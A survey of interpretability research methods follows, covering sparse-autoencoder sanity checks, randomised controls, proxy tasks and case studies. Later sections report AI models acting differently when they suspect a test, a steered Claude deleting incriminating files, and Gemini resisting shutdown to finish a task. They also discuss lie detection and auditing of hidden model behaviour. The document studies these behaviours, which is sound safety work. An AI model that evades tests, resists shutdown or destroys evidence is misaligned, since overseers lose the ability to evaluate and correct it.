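Sparse autoencoders can give the wrong answer even when their assumptions are right. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, using artificial activations whose true features they knew. They chose 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each activation by adding about 20 of them. They then trained four kinds of autoencoder with 3,200 dictionary entries, about 20 of them active at a time.

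When all 3,200 features were equally common, one kind of autoencoder recovered 99.9% of them. The other three kinds recovered almost none (one found only 3), yet each explained about 67% of the variance in the activations. So the data contained enough information to find the features, but an autoencoder could reconstruct the activations fairly well without finding them.

In a more realistic version, some features were common and others appeared as rarely as once in 300,000 examples. The best autoencoder recovered 43% of the features. The other three recovered 7% to 9%, and almost all the features they recovered were among the most common.

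### Misspecification

Méloux and colleagues cite an early case from 2021, when Bolukbasi and colleagues studied individual neurons in BERT. The sentences that most activated a neuron often seemed to share a theme, but sentences from another dataset suggested a different theme for the same neuron. If a neuron doesn't stand for any single concept, it is wrong to say that it detects one. Reading more sentences from the first dataset would only make the researcher more confident in this mistake, but trying a second dataset is an easy way to discover it.

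Some researchers hoped that sparse autoencoders would provide a complete list of a model's basic features. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested this with eight autoencoders for the same layer of GPT-2 Small, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 entries. They added entries from a larger dictionary to a smaller one. An entry that improved the reconstruction carried information that the smaller dictionary lacked, while one that made it worse duplicated information already there. According to Lin and Liu's summary, about a third of the larger dictionary's features were absent from the smaller one.

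A larger dictionary can add entries for combinations of features that a smaller one already covers. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six entries, one for each colour and shape, can describe a blue square by using "blue" and "square" together. A dictionary with nine entries, one for each combination, needs only one entry to describe it. Training rewards the autoencoder for using few entries at once, so it favours the nine combinations even though they add no information.

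Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second autoencoder on the dictionary directions of the first. It broke an entry for "Einstein" into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". They doubt that training ever larger autoencoders will produce one correct list, and advise researchers to try several sizes and choose the one that suits the task.

### Measuring one thing and claiming another

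The probe on random BERT probably picked up real information. A random network still turns different words into different activations, so information about words such as "wonderful" and "dull" can reach its later layers. The probe's score correctly measures how well those activations predict the verdict. The result becomes a false finding when a researcher claims it shows that BERT has learned to represent sentiment.

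In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues reset a model's weights to random values and found that some saliency maps barely changed. Those maps had the same problem, since they can't have revealed much about what the model had learned.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) found that this can happen with sparse autoencoders too. They trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. They sampled 100 features from each autoencoder and had a language model write an explanation of each feature from texts that activated it. The language model then used the explanation to judge whether marked tokens in a text activated the feature.

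In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. When Heap and colleagues gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, the scores fell to about chance, which rules out the explanation that any set of activations would score well.

The features in the random models tended to respond to only one token or a few, and a feature that responds only to "because" is easy to explain. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, which suggests they were more abstract, but the scores didn't reflect this. A good score therefore shows that a feature is easy to describe, not that the model learned it. However, random versions of the smaller models scored relatively low, and Heap and colleagues cite work on chess in which autoencoders extracted considerably more structure from trained networks than from random ones.

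Korznikov and colleagues instead randomised parts of the autoencoder. They fixed the dictionary directions at random values in one version, and fixed the weights that determine which inputs activate each entry in another. In a third, they let the directions move only a limited distance from their random starting values. These restricted autoencoders scored almost as well as normal ones on how readable their features were (0.87 against 0.90) and on detecting concepts with a few features (0.69 against 0.72). They did slightly better on editing facts (0.73 against 0.72).

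The third version is less random than it sounds. Its directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to their starting values, but that still allows a similarity of 0.6 to a perpendicular direction, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two unrelated directions in the main model studied typically have a similarity of only about 0.02, so training could still align the restricted directions with features much more closely than chance would. The experiment is good evidence that these scores aren't enough to validate an autoencoder's features, but it doesn't show that normal autoencoders learn nothing.

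Lin and Liu sum up the general problem as "Validation is not identification." In five of the ten papers in their main audit, researchers used a score of this general kind to support a causal claim without separately stating the assumptions needed to connect the two. In three more, they did so in part.

### Randomised controls

A randomised control applies the same method to a network that can't contain the claimed finding. Suppose a sentiment probe is right 78% of the time on a trained model, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. The same kind of probe, trained on a copy of the model with random weights, is right 70% of the time. The result then supports a claim about only the 8 points that training added, not all 28 points above guessing.

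One random copy might be unusually good or bad, so Méloux and colleagues recommend making many. With *B* random copies,

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as high as the trained model) / (*B* + 1)

If none of 100 copies reaches 78%, p is 1/101, or about .01. If 12 of them do, p is 13/101, or about .13, so the 8 points could easily be luck. With only 20 copies, p can't be lower than 1/21, or about .048, however good the trained model is.

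The researcher also has to decide what to randomise. The scores in this table are made up too.

| Control | Score | What the gap up to 78% measures |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model with the labels shuffled | 50% | Whether the activations contain any information about sentiment |
| All weights random | 70% | What training added |
| Trained word vectors, with all other weights random | 75% | What the trained layers added to the word vectors |

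The random copy would beat the shuffled-label control by 20 points, so beating that control doesn't show that a model has learned anything. Méloux and colleagues ask researchers to report which control they used.

They then tested a trained BERT against 100 random copies, using 1,000 sentences from film reviews. Probes on every layer predicted sentiment much better than guessing. None did significantly better than probes on the random copies, though the trained model's advantage grew in the later layers. When they tested for parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, only probes on the middle layers beat those on the random copies.

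A third test gave a more positive result. Méloux and colleagues used the small model Pythia-160m to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The trained word vectors alone explained about 45% of the variation, which fell to about 38% after the vectors passed through random layers. The final layers of the trained model did significantly better than the random ones, so training had given them some useful geographical structure.

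A model that fails to beat its control may still contain the information. Much of what a probe needs to identify parts of speech, for example, is already in the word vectors and survives the control's random layers, so the control can score well too. Beating the control doesn't show that the model uses the information. Méloux and colleagues call passing such tests "a very low bar".

### Matching the defences to the failures

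Nanda recommends several other checks, most of them in *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers*. They match the types of failure fairly well, although he doesn't organise them that way.

| Defence | What it mainly catches | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Show randomly chosen examples | Estimation error from a biased selection | A theme that exists only in one dataset |
| Reimplement key experiments | Estimation error from bugs | A correct measurement of the wrong thing |
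| Use a stricter significance threshold | Estimation error from chance | A real effect with an uninteresting cause |
| Collect several kinds of evidence | Misspecification | A wrong explanation that predicts all the evidence |
| Test the boring explanation | A mismatch between measurement and claim | A boring explanation that nobody thought of |

Cherry-picking means presenting only the most convincing examples, deliberately or not. Suppose a feature's label fits 12 of the 40 texts that activate it. Showing ten of those 12 could make the label look perfect, whereas a random ten of the 40 would include about three that fit. Nanda makes an exception for claims that something exists, because one trustworthy example is enough to support them.

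Nanda advises researchers to verify every experiment worth mentioning, or at least 75% of them, before writing a paper. He tries to reimplement a key experiment from scratch or get the same evidence with a different method, especially if the result is surprising. Using a different method is more informative when the original design might be flawed, because a faithful reimplementation would repeat the flaw.

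Nanda thinks researchers probably shouldn't use p < .05 as their significance threshold, and that in exploratory work they should doubt any result that doesn't reach p < .001. He quotes an analysis of 103 attempts to replicate psychology findings, which he credits to Gordon and colleagues (2021). Findings originally reported at p ≤ .005 replicated 74% of the time, compared with 28% for those between .005 and .05.

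Exploration needs the stricter threshold because it involves so many hypotheses. Suppose a researcher tests 1,000 hypotheses, of which only 10 are true, and detects 8 of the true ones at p < .05. About 50 false hypotheses will also pass, so only 8 of the roughly 58 apparent findings are real. At p < .001, about one false hypothesis will pass. Even if the researcher then detects only 5 of the true ones, about 5 of every 6 apparent findings are real.

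The psychology figures may not carry over directly. Recruiting more people is expensive, but an interpretability researcher can often run thousands of extra prompts cheaply, and with enough prompts even a tiny difference becomes statistically significant. A strict threshold also does not rule out a mismatched claim. In the made-up example, 70% on 1,000 sentences is more than 12 standard errors above guessing, so the probe on the random network would pass at p < .001.

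Nanda values different kinds of evidence partly because one kind can expose flaws in another. Reading a few cases by hand may be too weak to support a paper, but it can reveal a problem that doesn't show up in the summary statistics. Combining kinds of evidence doesn't always catch errors, though. In the work on group operations, most of the evidence fitted both explanations.

Nanda often dismisses a paper because he can see a simple, boring explanation that the authors didn't test. For the readable features in random transformers, the boring explanation was that many responded to single tokens. A researcher can ask a colleague for the most boring explanation of a result, then choose a control that could rule it out. Nanda guesses that at least half of all papers are basically useless because their authors weren't sceptical enough, which suggests that he doesn't expect peer review to catch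 these mistakes.

### Several explanations for one network

No routine check removes non-identifiability, because the competing explanations can all be free of bugs, statistically solid and better than a random control. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) studied the problem in a network small enough to search exhaustively. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

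XOR can be built from simpler logical steps in more than one way, for example:

(*a* OR *b*) AND NOT (*a* AND *b*)

(*a* AND NOT *b*) OR (*b* AND NOT *a*)

Both give the same answers, but they are different algorithms with different intermediate steps.

The researchers first looked for circuits and found many that computed XOR perfectly without the rest of the network. They could also assign several different sets of logical steps to the neurons in any one of these circuits. They then took two candidate algorithms and searched for places where the network might carry them out. Each algorithm achieved an interchange-intervention accuracy of 100% in several places.

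This network has only four possible inputs, and every explanation predicts the right output for all of them, so the choice of explanation doesn't affect the predictions. But nobody can test every input to a language model, so two explanations that agree on all the tested prompts may disagree on the next one.

One cause of non-identifiability is overdetermination, in which several parts of a network are each enough to produce the same behaviour. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example. The input *X* is 0 or 1, two neurons *A* and *B* both copy it, and the output is 1 if either neuron is 1. If the faithfulness test sets everything outside a circuit to zero, the circuit with only *A*, the circuit with only *B* and the circuit with both all pass. Preferring the smallest circuit still leaves two candidates, because *A* and *B* are interchangeable.

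Forcing one neuron to be 1 when the input is 0 does separate the three circuits.

| | Output when *X* = 1 | Output when *X* = 0 and *A* is forced to 1 | Output when *X* = 0 and *B* is forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full network | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Circuit with only *A* | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Circuit with only *B* | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Circuit with both | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Only the circuit with both neurons matches the network every time. More tests can only reduce the number of explanations that fit perfectly. In this example it is clear which interventions to try, but finding the right ones in a large network, where a backup may work only in some contexts, is an open problem.

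### Whether non-identifiability dooms the field

A critic could argue that mechanistic interpretability is doomed if it aims to find the one true algorithm inside a network and the evidence fits many. Méloux and colleagues reply that identifiability depends on the question as well as the network. In their framework, a researcher has to specify a set of questions about the network, the kinds of explanation allowed, and a measure *D* of how wrong an answer is. The error of an explanation *e* is then

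*L*(*e*) = average over the questions of *D*(network's actual answer, answer predicted by *e*)

The task is identifiable if exactly one explanation has the lowest error. Researchers are free to choose the questions, but which explanation best answers them is objective. For example, "how much does corrupting head 9.9 change the logit difference on these prompts?" has a single answer, but "is head 9.9 where the model chooses the name?" may not, because other heads could do the same job.

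When several explanations remain, Méloux and colleagues want researchers to report all of them, which they compare to reporting a confidence interval in a clinical trial. If faithfulness is the only test used in the two-neuron example, the right conclusion would be that either pathway is enough. They also think causal abstraction could help, because one high-level variable can cover several redundant pathways, although current tests of it still allow incompatible explanations.

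*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* leaves open whether an explanation needs to be unique. If the goal is only to predict or control a model, any explanation that allows this is acceptable, but researchers who think real understanding requires a single explanation will need stricter criteria than the field uses now.

This is a convincing defence of narrow claims, because a question about how one component affects one behaviour can have a definite answer. It is less reassuring for a researcher looking for a hidden goal, who needs an explanation that stays correct in untested situations, where the remaining explanations may make different predictions.

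## Proxy tasks and simple baselines as checks on progress

A finding can pass every randomised control and still be useless. Nanda said in his December 2025 talk that he wants insights that are both true and useful. His team at Google DeepMind tries to achieve both by planning its work around a North Star, which is the real goal, and a proxy task, which is an objective task available today that tracks progress towards that goal. The team's North Star always connects to making artificial general intelligence (AGI) turn out well. AGI here means AI that could do most of the intellectual work people do.

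The team needs proxies because its goals mostly concern models that don't exist yet. It wants developers to be able to find out how a future model will behave, but a model that recognises tests may behave well only during tests. One North Star is therefore to stop models from acting differently when tested. The proxy task is to try to suppress this behaviour in a current model that has it.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends choosing a proxy task only if success at it would make researchers believe they had come closer to the North Star. For example, if the North Star is detecting deception in future systems, the proxy task might be detecting lies in natural settings, such as when someone asks a model whether it faked its software tests. A researcher who doubts that these answers are really deceptive would learn little from a detector that flagged them. The team considers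 this doubt a reasonable ground for not studying lie detection until better examples turn up. It also thinks researchers should usually wait when the best available proxy is very poor, as with models that might one day reason in vectors instead of words.

Other researchers, including Sam Marks of Anthropic, use the term "downstream tasks" for nearly the same thing. The DeepMind team prefers "proxy" because the word is a reminder that the task is not the goal.

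### Benchmarks and internal metrics

| | Example | What a better score shows |
|---|---|---|
| Internal metric | How accurately a sparse autoencoder reconstructs activations | The method does its own job better |
| Benchmark | Success at steering a model towards a fixed list of concepts | The method beats others on that list |
| Proxy task | Stopping a current model from treating tests differently | The method may also work on future models, if they are similar enough |

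A proxy task can be a benchmark, but many are one-off experiments. Researchers should replace a task once it stops tracking the goal. They can also add awkward constraints on purpose. For example, to imitate work on a model too capable for people to check, they can show a current model's outputs only to a weaker model and not read the outputs themselves.

Internal metrics, such as an SAE's reconstruction error, are harder to connect to any goal. An SAE with no reconstruction error would be excellent, but nobody expects to train one. The DeepMind team could not say how low the error had to be, or what a slightly lower error would let anyone do.

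### Focused and exploratory projects

In a focused project, researchers choose the task first. Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang, whom the DeepMind team supervised, started from the problem that sometimes every training example contains a misleading cue that nobody can remove, such as signs that the model is in training. Their North Star was to control what a model learns from such data. Their proxy task was to train a model on data with a misleading cue in every example and stop it from learning the cue, without changing the data. After several ideas failed, they succeeded by removing the directions for unwanted concepts from the model's activations during training. They changed datasets along the way but kept the same goal and kind of task.

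An exploratory project starts from curiosity, within a fixed time limit, and uses a task at the end as a check. Oscar Obeso and Javier Ferrando were using SAEs to study why models make up facts when they found features that seemed to respond to whether the model knew anything about the person or thing under discussion. To test this, they steered the model with these features, which made it invent answers where it would normally have said "I don't know", or say "I don't know" to simple questions. Many steering vectors could disrupt a model's admissions of ignorance, so the result would be weak evidence if they had searched for a vector that did this. The team finds it convincing because Obeso and Ferrando found the features without reference to whether the model refused to answer.

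The check can be as simple as a prediction about the model. If a single direction controls whether a model refuses harmful requests, removing that direction should make it comply. Researchers can also predict which small change to a prompt will stop an unwanted behaviour. The team asks for predictions about behaviour, stated without interpretability terms. It considers "this SAE feature is causally meaningful and seems to represent evaluation awareness" worse evidence than "steering with a vector made from prompts about evaluation increases blackmail". Only the first statement depends on someone having labelled the feature correctly.

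Early-stage researchers often do better by setting a tentative task, working on it for a few days and then reconsidering it. The team did this with transcripts from the training of Google's Gemini 3 Pro. It looked for strange behaviour and for signs that the model recognised tests, and found examples of both, including a passage in which the model wrote that its trust in reality was fading. The work had been much less productive before the team chose something to look for.

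### Method minimalism

Once researchers have a task, the team recommends "method minimalism", or first trying the methods that are simplest and take the least work. These include changing the prompt, reading the model's written reasoning, writing the opening words of its answer, steering and probing. The team advises building something more complicated only after these have failed, and then comparing it with them as baselines. The comparison matters most when the contribution is a method, because a new method that performs worse than a prompt is not worth the extra work.

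The team admits to a bias towards elaborate techniques and thinks most interpretability researchers share it. Each layer of complexity adds settings to tune and places for bugs, and mistakes take longer to find in large models. The right starting point depends on what a researcher already has. Using tools that trace a model's computation also counts as a simple method if someone else has trained them and they run easily. The team would also welcome a very complex method if it performed best on an important task.

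This advice seems to conflict with choosing problems where interpretability has an advantage. If a problem was picked because it seemed to need access to a model's internals, there seems to be little reason to try prompting on it. The team answers that the researcher may have been wrong about the problem, and that trying simple methods for a few days is a quick way to find out.

### Sparse autoencoders in 2024

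The team's main example of measuring the wrong thing is its own experience with SAEs. In an April 2024 progress update, Google DeepMind said its two main goals were training SAEs on larger models and doing more basic science on them. That year, *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues) reported a better trade-off between accurate reconstruction and using few dictionary entries at once. Nanda later said that he hadn't learned much in the first half of 2024. The numbers had improved, but he couldn't tell whether the technique was useful for anything.

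The team then chose a task it expected SAEs to do well on, detecting harmful requests. It expected a probe built from a few interpretable features to respond to the harm itself, whereas an ordinary linear probe, which uses the whole activation, might learn accidental patterns in the training data and fail on unfamiliar prompts.

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported the results for Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model. They trained the probes on 4,046 prompts. Some were harmful requests inside jailbreaks, texts written to get past a model's refusals. Others contained a harmful request but were harmless overall, such as prompts that only asked how many words the request had. The hardest test used 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks and harmless framings that were absent from the training data.

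They scored probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe rates a randomly chosen harmful prompt above a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

| Probe | Training prompts | New prompts of the same kind | Unfamiliar kinds of prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the residual stream | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.999 |
| One SAE feature | Could not fit them | Worse than the linear probe | Worse than the linear probe |
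| About 20 SAE features | Fitted them | Nearly perfect | Distinctly worse than the linear probe |
| Linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction | 0.0009 lower than on the original activations | 0.0018 lower | 0.048 lower |

The prediction failed on the unfamiliar prompts, where SAEs were supposed to have the advantage. The last row suggests one reason, which is that the reconstruction lost information that hardly mattered on familiar prompts but mattered more on unfamiliar ones. Further training on chat data improved the SAEs but closed only about half the gap.

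The linear probe scored 0.999, so SAEs could do little better than tie with it. Smith and colleagues also became less sure that even a perfect SAE should have beaten the probe, because "harmful intent" may not break down into a few simple concepts. The result is better evidence of whether SAEs were useful for this task than of why they fell short.

SAEs did help in preparing the experiment. A feature that responded to question marks was among the best at separating harmful from harmless prompts, because only the harmless dataset contained questions. The researchers removed this and other formatting differences before comparing the probes. This also helped the linear probe, which might otherwise have relied on the question marks.

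### Wider tests of SAEs

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, ran a much broader test on 113 yes-or-no classification datasets. They looked for conditions where ordinary probes struggle, such as few training examples, very uneven classes, wrong labels, and test data unlike the training data.

Their main comparison imitates a practitioner who tries five standard methods, keeps whichever scores best on a validation set, and measures it on separate test data. The researchers then add SAE probes to the options and see whether the final score rises. This prevents the common mistake of training many SAE probes and reporting the one that happened to do best on the test data. With plenty of balanced data, the procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average score fell slightly. SAEs had no meaningful advantage with scarce data or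 uneven classes either. For wrong labels and shifted test data, the researchers compared SAE probes directly with logistic regression, a standard linear probe, and the SAE probes again did no better.

A feature that detected the phrase "living room" had an AUROC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 after the researchers translated the text into French, because it didn't respond to the French phrase at all. Its label was accurate for English text, but someone reading only English examples could have thought the feature represented the concept of a living room.

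SAE probes looked better when the baselines were weaker. SAE probes that read only the last token beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets. Versions that took each feature's highest value anywhere in the text beat the last-token baselines 19.6% of the time, but this comparison was unfair because only the SAE probes could use the whole text. When Kantamneni and colleagues gave the baselines a good way to use it too, the figure fell to 8.7%. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they say that stronger baselines repeatedly had this effect, and that they had wanted SAEs to win.

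They also compared eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. Newer designs scored better on reconstruction, the team's main measure of progress in 2024, but any improvement in probing was too small to be statistically significant.

These results are not fully independent of DeepMind's, since Nanda and Rajamanoharan worked on both. A separate benchmark, *AxBench* (2025), found that simple baselines also beat SAEs at steering. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) partly reversed that finding by using a supervised procedure to choose and label SAE features. These features steered almost as well as LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that *AxBench* uses as a reference. *AxBench* had therefore probably understated what SAE features can do when the right ones are chosen. But this way of choosing them requires supervision, and much of the appeal of SAEs was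 that they needed none.

The DeepMind team deprioritized basic SAE research but kept SAEs as a tool. It recommends using SAEs when researchers don't know what they are looking for, and collecting examples to make a probe or steering vector when they already have a concept in mind. There are exceptions, such as a study by Nguyen and colleagues in which SAEs seemed better for detecting personal information, though not when the text was only in English.

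The recommendation to use SAEs for discovery rests on less evidence, mostly individual successes like the question marks and the features for known and unknown people. Simpler methods can sometimes find the same things. For instance, an SAE feature led Kantamneni and colleagues to ungrammatical sentences that a well-known dataset had labelled as grammatical, but they later found that logistic regression picked them out too. The single feature was still considerably more accurate on the mislabelled sentences.

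### Evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

The team's post opens with an example from a pre-release safety assessment of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes 100 prompts that each give the model an apparent chance to misbehave for its own benefit, such as by deleting evidence just before an audit. Claude Sonnet 4, the previous model, misbehaved about 11% of the time. Sonnet 4.5 never did, but in more than 80% of cases it wrote that the situation looked like a test.

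To find out how much this mattered, the researchers chose 14 directions that might represent the model's recognition of tests. Ten were SAE features, with labels such as "Fake or suspicious content". The other four each came from a single pair of prompts. For one, they subtracted the activations at the end of "The following is a real scenario" from those at the end of "The following is a fictional scenario". They then steered the model away from each direction at every token.

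Steering away from any of the 14 directions made the model mention tests less often. With some directions the model also misbehaved, usually on 1% to 5% of prompts and at most on 8% or 9%. As a control, the researchers steered with ten random SAE features at the same strength as the chosen ones. These reduced mentions of tests by less and produced no misbehaviour, so a strong disturbance alone didn't explain the result.

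The control doesn't rule out a more specific side effect. A direction might represent both recognising tests and behaving ethically, so that steering away from it causes misbehaviour the unsteered model would never show, even in real use. Anthropic considers this less likely because neither the prompt pairs nor the features' labels referred to good or bad behaviour, but couldn't exclude it. One transcript gives reason for caution because the steered model deleted incriminating files without writing anything about the decision, whereas unsteered models that misbehave on these prompts usually do write about it. Anthropic suggests that the steered model may have been taking every available action without considering the ethics, or that steering may have impaired its reasoning.

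Retellings of the case often give the misalignment rate as 0% before steering and 8% after. The 8% figure is the highest result from 14 directions, and the researchers had tuned the steering strength to produce the largest effects they could without making the text incoherent. Recognising tests therefore probably affected the model's behaviour, but the figure isn't an estimate of how often Sonnet 4.5 would misbehave in real use.

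Steering had smaller effects on other tests. On 50 prompts about sabotaging research, it raised misbehaviour from zero to a few per cent, compared with over 40% for Sonnet 4. On a test about financial crime, misbehaviour stayed at zero. Anthropic concluded that the model behaved well partly because it recognised tests, and that it had also improved in other ways.

According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the best method was a steering vector from one pair of prompts, and SAEs failed to beat it despite years of work on them. Anthropic's comparison was less clear-cut than this, because the researchers gave all the SAE features the same strength but let the strength of the other vectors vary. In longer automated tests, one of the two directions that stood out for increasing several kinds of bad behaviour was an SAE feature. The case is good evidence that a very simple method was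 enough, but weaker evidence that it was better than SAEs.

### Shutdown resistance in Gemini 2.5 Pro

In the third case, the researchers didn't need the model's internals. Palisade Research had reported that some models sabotage attempts to shut them down, which could be a sign of a drive to survive. In a companion to its December post, Google DeepMind uses the term "science of misalignment" for research into whether a harmful action is a sign of misalignment.

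Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes an experiment modelled on Palisade's. Gemini 2.5 Pro had to solve a series of maths problems, running a command each time to get the next one. The third time, it also received a warning that running the command again would shut it down, so obeying would stop it from finishing the maths. The researchers counted the model as compliant only if it ran the command immediately. Looking through its files first counted as resistance.

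The researchers first read the model's reasoning. Even when the user had told the model in advance to allow a shutdown, it failed to comply in 16% of runs. In those runs, it wrote that it needed to finish its main task or at least save its progress. The researchers guessed that the instructions didn't make clear which order took priority, and tested this by changing the instructions.

| Version of the experiment | Immediate compliance in 1,000 runs |
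|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| The user says in advance to allow a shutdown | 84% |
| The user says that shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, but the model will also be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Original instructions, but shutdown comes after the maths | 100% |

The last two rows test the explanation in different ways. If the model had a drive to survive, it should have resisted when it faced replacement. If the conflict with the maths caused the resistance, removing that conflict should have ended the resistance even with the original instructions, and it did. The clearer instructions also worked on two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, in 500 runs each.

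The researchers say these results don't rule out a mild preference for survival, only that this experiment gives little evidence of one. Palisade's own clearer prompts reduced resistance without eliminating it. Palisade also found that some of OpenAI's Codex models, which specialise in programming, occasionally resisted even with DeepMind's wording. The prompt that produced 100% compliance made two changes, one of which was to tell the model to keep running the command. In some of the earlier failures, the model had stopped altogether, apparently believing that this was how to accept a shutdown.

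*Why Did My Model Do That?*, a later investigation of similar cases, raises this difficulty more generally. It found that carefully changing the prompt or environment was by far the most effective way to test an explanation, but warned that it can be hard to know exactly what each edit changed. The investigation also used no methods that look inside the model.

A commenter objected that DeepMind's explanation was not reassuring, because people worried about AI have long predicted that systems would avoid shutdown in order to finish a task. Almost any goal is easier to achieve for a system that stays switched on. Clear instructions can prevent one such behaviour, but nobody can list them all in a prompt. One of the researchers replied that pursuing an assigned task differs from a general tendency towards self-preservation, and that the experiment was no longer evidence of such a tendency.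 Both points can be right, because the experiment identified the cause of one behaviour but didn't show how models will act in conflicts that nobody has foreseen.

The case may also make simple methods look more powerful than they are, because the model stated its reasons openly. *How to design environments for understanding model motives* (March 2026) warns that when an environment contains conflicting instructions, investigators will often find the conflict and never get to the model's motives. It recommends harder and more realistic tasks as a better test of the methods.

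### When a proxy stops tracking the goal

A measure stops measuring well once people make it their target (Goodhart's law). The DeepMind team gives the example of a lie detector that spots explicit admissions in a model's reasoning, such as "I should lie now". It could score very well on a test set full of such admissions, but would miss a model that deceived people without writing any. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a sympathetic review of the team's post, argues that this risk affects the whole approach.

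The team advises researchers to look regularly for flaws in their own results. They should ask how a method could do well on the task without bringing them closer to the goal, ask what they would miss by looking only at the score, and test the method on a different kind of data. For the lie detector, this could mean collecting lies in which the model never mentions lying. If the detector fails on them, the researchers need to change the task before improving the detector further. The North Star gives them a way to judge the task other than by the score.

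A proxy can also fail because the models change. Simon Willison, a software developer, quotes Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, which left out the full results of an older set of misalignment tests. The model said so often that it was being tested that Anthropic no longer trusted the results to show how it would behave in a real situation.

The clearest check on a popular proxy is *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, August 2026). SAEs and similar tools had helped researchers in auditing games, and the paper tested whether these tools also help explain behaviour that nobody deliberately trained into a model.

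They had an AI agent search for odd behaviour in models' responses to real users, then edit the prompts to find the cause. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misdescribed a function that generates random numbers in 26 of 30 responses. After the agent renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in 1 of 30. Another AI model then read the original conversation and a proposed edit, and estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. In some runs, it could consult one of three tools that read the activations of the model being studied. One was an SAE, and the other two were language models trained to describe activations or answer questions about them.

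None of the tools improved the predictions for either of the two models studied, even with predictors from three companies. An overnight automated search for better ways to use the tools didn't help. The tools' output usually included descriptions of both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely a statement that one caused the other. One tool's output included an explicit causal statement for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

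Karvonen and colleagues explain why the same tools do well in auditing games. A secret trained into a model can stand out in its activations as a concept that appears nowhere in the conversation, but the cause of a natural behaviour is often an ordinary part of the prompt, which the predictor can already see. The DeepMind team had noticed another shortcut in the best-known auditing game. The auditors received training data that included obviously suspicious documents, so some succeeded with what amounted to a sophisticated text search.

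Karvonen and colleagues also question whether such tools are good at suggesting new explanations. They examined four published cases in which the tool that describes activations in words had suggested the cause of a behaviour. In all four, Claude Opus could guess the cause from a description of the behaviour alone. Four cases are very few, and none tested SAEs, but they show why claims that a tool has discovered an explanation need a baseline too.

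The experiment has its own limits as a proxy. It excluded steering and activation patching, because changing the model would come close to running the test whose result the predictor was supposed to predict. Every behaviour also had a cause that changing the prompt could reveal, but developers most want these tools for questions that changing the prompt can't settle, such as whether a model recognised that it was being tested without saying so.

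Yogesh takes the criticism further in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*. He warns that a tool that puts activations into words can invent the thoughts it is supposed to detect, and he sees this as a reason to doubt that progress on proxy tasks amounts to understanding. Karvonen and colleagues did find cases where the tools misled the predictor, but they needed a proxy task with a strong baseline to show how little the tools helped overall.

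On Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, Karvonen and colleagues apply the result to the company's own system cards, which often contain claims, based on these tools, about what a model believed or intended. They recommend treating such causal claims as only suggestive and testing them with interventions where possible. They also suggest reporting separately what a reader could have learned from the transcript alone, which most of the cards' case studies don't do.

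## Whether to aim at usefulness or at full understanding

Choosing projects by their proxy tasks means taking a side in a dispute about what mechanistic interpretability is for. Some researchers want to explain entire networks and expect practical uses to follow. Others want to solve particular safety problems with whatever partial understanding they can get. Gao defends the goal of explaining entire networks, which the Google DeepMind team has given up.

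### How the doubts grew

Stephen Casper of MIT, whom the DeepMind team thanks among others for making its points earlier, argued in 2023 that engineers working on real alignment problems hardly used interpretability tools. He complained that researchers chose tasks a short program could solve, relied on human experts to come up with explanations, and judged results by intuition. He wanted them to show that an explanation could predict how a model handles unusual inputs, guide an edit to the model, or yield a simpler program that replaces it. He also wanted interpretability tools judged by the same standard as simpler methods. A reader from Redwood Research replied that a lack of useful tools needn't be worrying if researchers have a clear plan for developing them, but that many in the field had only a rough intuition.

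Nanda took part in a December 2023 dialogue on the same question, *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* One participant opened by saying that existing work was far from useful and explained too little of what models do, but that the field was young and could still improve.

Meanwhile, sparse autoencoders (SAEs) were raising hopes. *The Story So Far*, a September 2026 history of the field on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes excitement and tens of millions of dollars in funding after the first results in 2023. By 2024 and 2025, different teams were getting different features from the same model, and a feature labelled "God" might respond to any text that expressed awe. In January 2025, Sharkey and colleagues still set out a single agenda for scientific and engineering goals. Two months later, Google DeepMind reported its disappointing results on harmful requests and moved away from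 basic SAE research.

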